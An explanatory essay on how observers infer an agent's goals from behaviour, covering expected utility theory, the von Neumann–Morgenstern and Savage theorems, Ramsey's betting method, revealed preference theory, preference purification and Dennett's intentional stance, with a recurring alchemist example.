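# Ascribing goals to agents from their behaviour: imputed preferences and the agent's own purposes

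## How choices are turned into preferences

An observer ascribes a goal to an agent from its behaviour by watching what it does and inferring what it wants. The best-known method is expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice. If the agent's choices are consistent enough, the observer can derive from them a ranking of outcomes, a numerical scale for those outcomes and, in some versions of the theory, the agent's beliefs. The method works on anything that chooses this consistently, which leaves open whether the derived preferences reflect the agent's own purposes.

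An alchemist has spent years heating lead to try to make gold. An observer notes that he chose this over other things he could have done, and she concludes that he prefers heating lead. On her account he is getting exactly what he prefers, whereas he would say that he is failing.

Both descriptions fit the same years at the furnace. The observer has found an imputed preference, one assigned to a system because it fits the system's behaviour. The alchemist is describing an adopted purpose, an end that he has taken on and by which he can judge his work a success or a failure. Whether an observer could infer the purpose from the preference depends on what it is to have a goal, and there are four main views. One, which descends from the economist Paul Samuelson, is that a preference is a pattern of choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view is that a system has whatever goals best predict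 its conduct when we treat it as a rational agent. Control theorists locate a purpose inside the system, in a standard against which it compares what it senses. Some philosophers of action reserve the word "purpose" for an end that the agent itself has adopted.

### Options, states, outcomes

Decision theorists split a choice into parts. An option is something the agent can choose. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent does not control and may be uncertain about. An outcome is what results from the option and the state together. Here is one way to set out the alchemist's morning:

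| | Heat turns lead into gold | Heat leaves lead as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the lead | Gold | Hot lead |
| Sell the lead | A few coins | A few coins |

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two uses of the word. Many economists use it to mean choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists mean a judgement that explains the choices.

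A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that ranking options by their expected utility matches the agent's preferences. Utility here does not mean pleasure or welfare. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades. If that is what she most wants, it has the highest utility for her.

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the alchemist's utilities are 1 for gold, 0 for hot lead and 0.1 for a few coins, and he thinks heating lead has a one-in-five chance of turning it into gold. Heating the lead then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, against 0.1 for selling it, so he lights the furnace. This calculation starts with his beliefs and desires and ends with a choice, so an observer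 who sees the lit furnace has to work backwards to infer his utilities and probabilities.

### Measuring utility with gambles

Early in the twentieth century, many economists doubted that people had numerical utilities to discover. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn how they rank the three drinks. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, but so do 100, 0 and −8. Followers of Vilfredo Pareto therefore proposed describing preferences by rank alone.

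However, a ranking of outcomes is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two others with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2.5. But if only the order matters, we can relabel the 5 as a 10, which raises the second gamble's expected utility to 5 and makes it the better choice. Which gamble maximises expected utility would then depend on an arbitrary labelling.

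Letting the agent choose between gambles solves this problem, because such choices carry information about the size of the gaps between options. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and it became widely known through von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In their example, which uses the same drinks, the tea-drinker chooses between a cup of coffee and a glass that a chance device will fill with tea or milk, at even odds. If he takes the coffee, then coffee is further above milk in his preferences than tea is above coffee.

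With other odds the observer can measure exactly. Let her take the best and the worst outcomes on her list and set u(best) = 1 and u(worst) = 0. To place some outcome B in between, she offers the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with some probability and otherwise the worst. At 50% the agent takes B, and at 90% the gamble. Somewhere in the middle the agent stops minding. If that happens at 70%, the two options must have the same expected utility, so

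u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The same method assigns utilities to later outcomes that fall outside the original range. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting the old best outcome for certain and an even chance of getting either a new outcome C or the old worst outcome. Since the old best has utility 1 and the old worst has utility 0, half of u(C) equals 1, so u(C) is 2.

The 0 and the 1 are conventions, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. Von Neumann and Morgenstern rely on this comparison. The science of heat also began with only the sensation that one body is warmer than another, and the numbers came later, with the theory. If the observer had assigned 1 to the worst outcome and 5 to the best, B's value would have been 3.8, which is seven tenths of the way from 1 to 5. The two scales are related by u′ = 4u + 1. In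 general, if u fits an agent's preferences, so does any u′ = au + b with a positive, and no other function does.

It makes no sense to say that B is 70% as good as the best outcome, because the ratio changes with the scale. We also cannot use utilities to compare how much two people value an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who rank three holidays, and gambles over them, in the same way. They would have the same utility function even if the top choice were a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other.

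### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The procedure assumes that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, which might seem to beg the question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by stating conditions on the preferences themselves under which the procedure must succeed. They argued the point informally in the first edition of their book and added the derivation from axioms as an appendix to the second. In the usual modern form there are four axioms, on preferences over lotteries, that is, over options that yield outcomes with known probabilities:

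- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them level.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is level with B.
- Independence: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, this does not change when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with some third lottery.

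If and only if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω. The function is unique up to the change of scale just described.

This works roughly as follows. Continuity gives every outcome a place on the scale, as it gave B 0.7. If a lottery gives an even chance of B or another outcome D, where u(D) is 0.4, then by independence the agent will not mind if we replace B and D with the gambles that match them. The result is a gamble on gambles, which by the ordinary rules of probability gives a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst. (Some presentations list the agent's acceptance of this reduction to a single gamble as a fifth axiom.) Any lottery can be reduced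 in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. An agent who prefers a larger chance of the best outcome therefore ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The usual reason to expect an agent to satisfy the transitivity axiom is the money pump argument. Suppose someone is willing to trade A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. If she starts with A, she will make both trades and then give up C plus a small fee to get A back. She ends up where she started, less the fee, even though she was willing to make each trade. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies this argument to evolution. Competition may eliminate agents that others can exploit, and the survivors may then be well modelled as maximising something even if nobody designed them to.

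The other axioms are more doubtful. Continuity implies that for a small enough risk of death you would gamble your life for $10. Many people say they never would, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence fares worse, because people violate it in a well-known experiment that they do not regret. The economist Maurice Allais devised the original in the 1950s. In a version with one hundred numbered tickets, the choices look like this:

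| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose gamble 2 over gamble 1, since it pays for certain, and gamble 3 over gamble 4, since both are risky. No utility function on these sums of money fits that pair of choices, because choosing gamble 2 over gamble 1 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), while choosing gamble 3 over gamble 4 requires it to be smaller.

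So the theorem has content, because some behaviour has no expected-utility description, at least while the outcomes stay as listed. This is awkward for anyone who uses expected utility theory to interpret people. Buchak's *Decision Theory*, a survey of the theory's uses in philosophy, traces that project from Ramsey to Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Lewis thought it nearly true by definition that rational agents maximise expected utility by their own beliefs and desires, which threatens to make ordinary people unintelligible. Buchak's solution is to interpret a person's preferences as a whole. For example, someone who gets up at seven to run but occasionally sleeps through the alarm still prefers to exercise in the morning. This seems an accurate description of how we interpret people, but it means that the interpreter decides which choices count as lapses.

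### Drawing out beliefs as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and interpreted them as long-run frequencies, but few real choices involve known frequencies. An alchemist, for example, acts on his own opinion about whether lead can be turned into gold. An observer who knows neither his opinion nor his desires has to infer both from his choices. Similarly, a man who turns down a bet on rain may think rain is unlikely, or he may not want the prize.

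Ramsey found a way to separate them. He looked for an event that the agent does not care about in itself (he called such a proposition "ethically neutral"), for instance that the number of stars is even. Call it N, and take two prizes, a and b, of which the agent prefers a. Offer one bet that pays a if N is true and b if not, and another that pays b if N is true and a if not. If the agent does not mind which way round the prizes are staked, then

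P(N)u(a) + (1 − P(N))u(b) = P(N)u(b) + (1 − P(N))u(a),

which simplifies to (2P(N) − 1)(u(a) − u(b)) = 0. The prizes differ in utility, so P(N) is one half. The observer has learned a degree of belief without knowing how much the agent values either prize. Neutrality matters here, as the algebra in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* makes plain: if the truth of N changed what a prize was worth to the agent, the utilities on the two sides would no longer match.

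The observer can use N to measure the agent's utilities without knowing any probabilities beforehand. She assigns utility 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best, then looks for an outcome that the agent ranks equally with a bet that gives the best prize if N holds and the worst if it doesn't. That outcome has utility one half. If she replaces the best prize in the bet with this outcome, anything the agent ranks equally with the new bet has utility one quarter. She can repeat this step to make the scale as fine as she likes.

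Then she turns to beliefs. To learn how likely the agent thinks some event X is, she finds a prize a that he ranks level with a bet paying b if X and c if not. The two have the same expected utility, so

P(X) = (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)).

Suppose the alchemist is indifferent between a prize with utility 0.4 and a bet that pays the best prize if today's batch turns to gold and the worst if it does not. His degree of belief that the batch will turn to gold is then 0.4, provided each prize is worth the same to him whether or not it does. An observer who could offer him such bets would learn that he believes in transmutation, which she had not learned from years of watching him heat lead.

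Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that avoids the neutral events. Some of Ramsey's conditions are also hard to see as demands of rationality. He requires a neutral event with probability one half and a prize exactly midway between any two others, but an agent could lack both and still be sensible.

Most economists use the version that Leonard Savage gave in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage treats an option, or "act", as an assignment of outcomes to states. In his example, which Buchak repeats, a cook wonders whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it is the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage then defined belief by preference. If you would rather stake the better of two prizes on heads than on tails, you count as thinking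 heads more likely. This definition requires that the size of the prize not affect which event you would stake it on, and that an outcome be as good in one state as in another. Savage made both requirements axioms. He also needed an axiom similar to independence, which lets us ignore any state where two acts have the same outcome when we compare them. He proved that an agent whose preferences over acts satisfy all six of his axioms maximises expected utility relative to exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale.

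Getting so much from preferences requires a list of acts that includes every assignment of outcomes to states, and the agent has to rank them all. The list for a walk therefore includes an act that yields "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains, which nobody could perform. Describing the outcomes more carefully makes the problem worse. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcomes must mention the weather for the axioms to be plausible, and then there must be an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. Richard Jeffrey's later theory does without such acts, but the preferences no longer determine a unique set of beliefs. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely.

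### What the theorems take as given

All these results start from a complete ranking. If a preference is a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, because an agent who must choose will take one thing or the other. Completeness is much less obvious if a preference is a judgement. Someone may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and it is not clear that having no view is irrational. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called completeness a hypothesis. They granted that it might be more realistic to allow for pairs an individual cannot rank, and thought that how often this happens was "a question of fact".

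The theorems require a complete preference ranking, but people's actual choices cover only a tiny part of it. The ranking therefore has to consist of dispositions, meaning what the agent would choose if someone offered the choice. But being offered a choice can also change what the agent believes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a choice between peace in Syria and a gamble that yields either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano. Anyone who seriously believed they faced that choice would have very different beliefs about the world from the ones the observer set out to measure. Many preferences also concern things no one can choose, such as that no hurricane should strike Puerto Rico, an example in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*.

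The theorist also lists the options and outcomes before applying the axioms. The table above has gold and hot lead as separate outcomes. An observer who had never heard of alchemy would list "lead heated" and "lead sold" instead, and the alchemist's behaviour would satisfy the axioms on the observer's list too.

An agent who satisfies the axioms behaves as if she were maximising the expected value of some function. The existence of such a function is a fact about her ranking and does not imply that she computes anything. She need not even have the concept of expected utility, as another encyclopedia article titled *Decision Theory* points out. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, the theorems likewise show that we can represent an agent as having precise strengths of belief and desire, but the theory does not presuppose that she has them.

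Buchak separates two disputes about the utility function. One is whether preferences define an agent's utilities or are only evidence of them. The other is whether utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, or just a convenient summary of the preferences. A functionalist thinks that utility is a real mental state, but also that it is partly defined by its role in producing preferences. Ramsey seems to have changed his mind on a related question. In 1926 he measured beliefs as psychological facts, but in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript from 1929, he treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Whichever view is right, the same behaviour may fit several pairings of beliefs with goals, as Levine notes.

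The axioms of decision theory describe consistency, though decision theorists often say that their subject is instrumental rationality, or taking the means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether these are the same, since there are many ways to have consistent preferences and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends. For example, an alchemist who heats lead every day is consistent, but consistency alone does not show whether heating lead is his end or a useless means to some other end.

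In the textbook's example, you are offered an apple or a banana and take the apple because you wrongly believe that the banana is made of wax. Your choice does not show that you prefer apples to real bananas. The ranking of what you would pick differs from the ranking of what you think you are picking between whenever you are mistaken about your options. The alchemist is also mistaken about his options. He ranks "make gold" above "sell the lead" and lights the furnace because he believes that this is a way to make gold, but the observer records that he prefers hot lead.

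The observer could correct her notes and put gold at the top of the alchemist's utility function. Her numbers would then show each day's result falling short of what he hoped for. The preference would still be imputed, because she chose it for its fit with what he does. It is an adopted purpose only if he has taken it on, so that he himself counts the day a failure when he opens the furnace and finds lead.

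## The view that a preference is a pattern of choice

Some economists would accept the observer's notes on the alchemist as they stand. By "he prefers heating lead to selling it", they mean only that he heats it when he could sell it, or would do so if he had the choice. The notes don't cover his hopes, so his hopes can't make them false. Philosophers call this view behaviourism about preference. Economists use the name revealed preference theory for both the view and the mathematics behind it. A revealed preference is one that an observer identifies from what someone chose when something else was available.

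### Samuelson's programme

Paul Samuelson started the programme in 1938. By then most economists followed Pareto in describing consumers only by how they ranked bundles of goods, but Samuelson thought a ranking was still unobservable. He wanted to replace it with a restriction on purchases that anyone could check. If a buyer takes bundle A when he could have afforded bundle B, he should not take B on another occasion when he could have afforded A.

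As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson's restriction did not yield everything that the older theory implied about demand. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap by extending the restriction to chains of choices, so that a buyer who takes A over B and B over C must not take C over A. But his result also meant that any buyer who obeys the extended restriction has a utility function that yields the same demand, so a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying methods for deriving it from purchases.

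Economists can use these methods without agreeing about what a preference is. Behaviourism is the further claim that the preferences in economic models are nothing more than patterns in choice. It does not extend to everyday uses of the word. In Beck's example, an economist who is a behaviourist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her state of mind, while denying that "prefers" has that meaning in her models.

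### Why leave the mind out?

The best-known defence of the view is Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Responding to colleagues who wanted to bring psychology and brain science into economics, they argued that economic models are about choices, not the brain, so findings about the brain cannot contradict them. A commentator at Econlib (2006) found this sensible as far as it went, since no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that they came close to winning the argument by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, replied that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because parts of its content could not be revealed by any general choice procedure.

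The philosopher Johanna Thoma makes a more modest case in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She points out that people deliberate over some choices and make others from habit, impulse or a sense of duty, and that psychologists disagree about the mechanisms. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. The same mathematics describes all of these choices if they are consistent. An economist who required a considered judgement behind every preference would have to leave out many of these choosers.

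This is a good reason not to build a detailed psychology into the theory, but it is not a reason to prefer behaviourism to functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, and they too can leave open what fills that role. Beck argues that functionalism therefore offers the same generality and independence from neuroscience, while still treating preferences as states that produce choices.

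### How choices can refute the theory

If a preference is just what someone chooses, any single choice fits some preference, but two choices can conflict. Suppose a man goes shopping for fruit twice. On the first trip, apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and he buys four apples and one orange. On the second, apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and he buys one apple and four oranges.

| | Cost of 4 apples, 1 orange | Cost of 1 apple, 4 oranges | What he buys |
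|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $2, oranges $1 | $9 | $6 | 4 apples, 1 orange |
| Apples $1, oranges $2 | $6 | $9 | 1 apple, 4 oranges |

On the first trip he could have bought the orange-heavy bundle and had $3 left for more fruit. If he always values more fruit, he must rank the apple-heavy bundle strictly above it. On the second trip he could have bought the apple-heavy bundle and had $3 left, so he must rank the two bundles the other way round. No utility function that always increases with more goods fits both purchases.

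The general test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Let pᵢ be the prices on trip i and xᵢ the bundle that the buyer takes, and write pᵢ·xⱼ for what bundle xⱼ would cost at the prices of trip i. If pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, he could have had xⱼ for the same money or less, so his choice reveals that he ranks xᵢ at least as high as xⱼ. Such comparisons can also be linked in a chain. The axiom requires that

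if the choices reveal xᵢ to be at least as good as xⱼ, directly or through a chain, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

In other words, when he took xⱼ, the bundle xᵢ was not available for less.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is all the consistency an economist needs. For any finite list of purchases, the axiom holds if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford. (In a concave function, further helpings of the same thing never add more than earlier ones did.) Both conditions are also equivalent to a third, which a computer can check: there are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of trips,

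uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ(pⱼ·xᵢ − pⱼ·xⱼ).

Here uᵢ is the utility of the bundle from trip i, and λⱼ is roughly the utility of an extra dollar on trip j. For the man buying fruit, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

When the numbers do exist, they yield a utility function. Suppose a second buyer faces the same prices but takes one apple and seven oranges on the first trip, and seven apples and one orange on the second. Each bundle costs $9 when he buys it, and the other would have cost $15, so his choices satisfy the axiom. Setting both us to 9 and both λs to 1 gives

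u(a, r) = the smaller of 2a + r and a + 2r,

for a apples and r oranges. On the first trip 2a + r is simply what a bundle costs, so nothing he can afford scores above 9, and his purchase scores exactly 9. The same reasoning works for the second trip. He need not have done any of this arithmetic, and other functions would fit his two purchases as well.

The test depends on several assumptions. Without the assumption that more is better, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any purchases. The buyer's tastes must also stay the same between trips. Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025) note in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism* that if preferences could change at every moment, an economist could explain any behaviour as expressing the preference of that moment, and would gain little by doing so.

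The list of goods has to stay fixed too. Perhaps the first buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality. If "apples at $2" and "apples at $1" are different goods, he never chose between the same bundles twice, and the contradiction disappears. If an economist redescribes the goods whenever the test fails, no choice can refute the theory.

Even with all this settled, some choices cannot violate the axiom. If a buyer returns to the same shop at the same prices with twice the money and spends all of it, nothing he buys can violate it. Similarly, the alchemist faces the same two options every morning and always lights the furnace, so we learn very little from his consistency.

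### Can a summary of choices explain them?

The main objection to behaviourism is that a preference defined by choice cannot explain the choice. If you say that I chose the vegetarian dish because I prefer it, then on the behaviourist's definition you have said only that I chose it because I chose it. The preference also could not cause the choice, since nothing causes itself. Economists seem to cite preferences as causes, so Beck concludes that behaviourism misdescribes how they use the word "preference".

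A similar difficulty arises for someone who is still deciding. She can ask herself what she wants and let the answer guide her, but if her preference is whatever she will choose, she has nothing to consult beforehand. Her utility function may still be of some use to her even if it only summarises her ranking, the reading that Wedgwood calls "operational" in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*. If it is fitted to her simpler choices, it can show which option in a complicated case would be consistent with them, but it gives her no reason to want what she chose in the simpler cases.

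Behaviourists can reply that there is more than one kind of explanation. Vredenburgh (2020) argues in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that the objections presuppose a view of explanation that the revealed preference theorist should reject. We can explain a choice by unifying it with others, showing how they fit into a pattern. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949. He imagined someone objecting that a map made only from behaviour could not explain behaviour, and answered that a map of England, made only from the terrain, does explain the terrain. This is persuasive for prediction, because a traveller can use a map to find out what lies over the next hill. But he can't use it to find out how the hill came to be there, which is closer to what we ask when we want to know why someone did something.

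Thoma examines what an answer to that question would need. Everyday, or "folk-psychological", explanation cites a belief and a desire that together caused the action and were also the agent's reasons for it. In her example, she drinks coffee at breakfast one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to keep her nerves down. Her flatmate can explain both choices by briefly describing a couple of general desires.

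Suppose the flatmate builds a decision-theoretic model. If the outcomes are "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", her choices contradict each other, assuming she was not indifferent on either day. To make them consistent, he must include the caffeine and the meeting in the outcomes, and probably whether she is late and whether the milk is running out. The preferences in his model are therefore between long descriptions of whole situations, whereas the desires in his everyday explanation were for simple things such as the taste of coffee.

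Thoma argues that these detailed preferences explain very little even if they are mental states. If a child swapped one picture card for another and, asked why, said that she preferred it, we would think she was making fun of us. We wanted to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set, or would help her in a later game. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card and the situation would not help, because we still could not tell which features she chose the card for and which she put up with.

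An observer who sees enough choices may be able to infer the simpler desire that explains them. But she can infer it just as well from a pattern of choices as from a pattern of mental rankings. Calling the detailed preferences mental also creates a problem, because people often have no such mental states. Someone half awake who makes coffee because she likes it has probably never formed an attitude to "coffee on a day with no meeting, when I am not late and there is enough milk". She still acts intentionally and for a reason, and her choice may be sensible.

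Thoma defends the behaviourist reading partly by conceding that a decision-theoretic model will not by itself explain actions in the everyday way. To say that the alchemist wants gold is to explain his conduct by an everyday desire. An observer may infer that desire from his choices, but on Thoma's account it is a further hypothesis and not one of the preferences in the model.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects this division of labour. He holds that preferences in economics are people's overall rankings of their alternatives, that the theory of rational choice restates everyday explanation, and that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable". Beck adds that preferences look uninformative only when we try to explain one choice at a time. If a utility function fits a large set of choices, we can rule out every mechanism that could not have produced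 them all, and so learn something about their causes.

To show the difference, Beck supposes that we observe Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea then summarises what we saw perfectly. But it is false as a claim about the mechanism that produces her choices, because that mechanism would lead her to choose tea on the day of a meeting.

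This refutes the view that preferences are just the choices on record. But most behaviourists, Thoma included, also count the choices an agent would make, and their view also implies that the function is false, since she would choose tea before a meeting. On this version, ascribing a preference means making a claim about how the agent would behave in situations nobody has observed, rather than just summarising observations. This raises the question of what makes such a claim true.

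### Prediction and welfare without psychology

Many economists can leave that question open because they are not trying to explain why people act. They estimate a utility function from choices in some situations and use it to predict choices in others. For example, a finance ministry can use accurate predictions of coffee sales after a tax without knowing whether customers were thinking about taste or about their nerves.

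Predicting an agent's choice requires some psychological information, because the choice depends on what he believes his options to be. Thoma (2020) accepts this in *In defence of revealed preference theory* and calls the resulting view a "limited mentalism". On this view, the agent's beliefs affect how his options are described, but his preferences are still a matter of what he chooses.

Welfare accounting needs little more than a pattern of choice. By the usual convention in economics, people are better off when they get what they rank higher. If prices change and a buyer with stable preferences can still afford his old bundle but takes another, an economist can record that he is no worse off, knowing only the prices and what he bought. However, the convention itself cannot be inferred from choices. It treats each person as the authority on his own welfare and his choices as expressing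 that authority, which is hard to maintain when those choices conflict.

### Mistaken choices and true preferences

In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students whether they would rather have a coffee mug or a sum of money, for each of a range of sums. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Every student would leave with either a mug or some money, so both groups faced the same choice. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, probably because a loss matters more to people than an equal gain.

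A behaviourist who only wants to predict choices can treat "keeping my mug" and "getting a mug" as different outcomes. An economist who has to decide whether people would gain from a policy that hands out mugs needs a single value for a mug, but people's choices imply one value for keeping a mug and another for getting one.

Many behavioural economists respond by treating some choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen if he had reasoned correctly, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those reconstructed preferences. Hausman named this approach preference purification. Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on it in their work on "nudges", small changes in how options are presented that are meant to make people better off by their own judgement. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited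 cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this divides a person in two. A rational agent with consistent preferences, whose wishes carry authority, is inside a psychological shell of hunger, inattention and habit that stops it from getting what it wants. Economists have studied the shell in detail, but they assume that the inner agent is rational without offering a psychology for it.

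The objection is strongest when nothing outside the person determines which choice was the mistake. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose snacks to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars than those who chose after lunch. The time at which they chose is no reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices seem inconsistent. But the inconsistency does not show whether the workers truly preferred apples, because always choosing the Mars bar would be just as consistent as always choosing the apple. Similarly, expected utility theory provides no basis for deciding which of the two conflicting choices in Allais's gambles to revise.

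Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume that they wanted to pay less. Their choices can be judged against an objective ranking by price. The mug and snack examples have no such ranking. Sunstein and Thaler's own cafeteria example has a similar problem. They suppose that customers take whatever is displayed most prominently and have no firm preferences before the manager arranges the counter, so there are no earlier preferences for her to recover.

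Purifying preferences also means abandoning behaviourism, because a true preference in this sense may never show up in a choice. Krautwurm and Wichardt try to keep both ideas by separating preferences from goals. In their model, people always choose what they prefer at that moment, but those preferences come from intermediate goals, such as eating healthily, which serve "terminal" goals, such as a long life. In their example, Alfons chooses cake in the cafeteria because he is hungry and it is in front of him. This need not be a mistake in the circumstances, but moving the salad to the front might still help him live longer, which he wants.

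This gives the economist a standard for judging a choice, if she can identify the terminal goals. Krautwurm and Wichardt propose to infer them from long-run patterns of behaviour, and they warn that a wrong inference could harm the people it was meant to help. The alchemist's most stable long-run pattern is heating lead, so an observer using their method could easily mistake his means for his end.

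## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts the system

On Daniel Dennett's approach, an observer asks what the alchemist would have to believe and want for his conduct to be reasonable, and uses the answer to predict what he will do next. Suppose she decides that he wants gold and believes that heat can turn lead into it. She can then predict that he will test the cooled metal with acid, and that he will switch to heating tin if a colleague he trusts reports success with it. She could predict neither if she looked only for stable patterns in his choices and found that he prefers heating lead to selling it. On Dennett's view, if no other interpretation predicts the alchemist better, he really does want gold.

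### The intentional stance

Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981) he compares three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. The design stance relies on the assumption that the thing will work as designed, so you can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

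To take the intentional stance towards something, you work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Most of the content of these ascriptions comes from what the system "ought" to believe and want. Dennett's default rule for beliefs is to credit the system with every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the system believes is a means to these. We can ascribe false beliefs and strange desires too, but each needs a special explanation, and the explanation of a false belief will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. An alchemist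 who wrongly thinks he can make gold may be right that respected authors report having made it, and that many substances change when heated.

The intentional stance seldom predicts a single action. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, and the stance predicts only that the player will make one of them. It also works to some extent on things other than people. A clam that "believes" there is danger will keep its shell shut, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect a pump from lightning by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground.

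For Dennett, something is a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and it has a given belief or desire if that belief or desire appears in the most predictive interpretation. He argues that this does not make everything a believer, using the example of the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But this interpretation gives us no new predictions, because we already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

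### Solving for beliefs and desires together

An interpreter cannot predict what an agent will do from a desire alone. He also needs to know how the agent believes he can satisfy it, so he has to work out the agent's beliefs and desires together. Ramsey separated them by offering bets, but an agent can respond to a bet only if he understands its description. Donald Davidson wanted a method for an interpreter who does not yet know the agent's language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that such an interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of what a speaker believes, and so must work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of his words together. He modelled this method on decision theory, which derives both beliefs and desires from preferences.

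Suppose a man shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears, and one day shouts it at a large dog. The word may cover large dogs, or he may have mistaken the dog for a lion. The interpreter can only decide by asking which answer makes better sense of the rest of what he says and does. Davidson recommended looking for a theory on which the speaker is, by the interpreter's own standards, consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

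The speaker who shouts "Ionlay!" is Karl, from Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis supposes that we know everything about Karl as a physical system, including how he would move in circumstances that never arise, and asks how these facts determine what he believes, desires and means. Lewis wants to know what makes one interpretation of Karl correct and another incorrect, not how a real investigator would identify the correct one.

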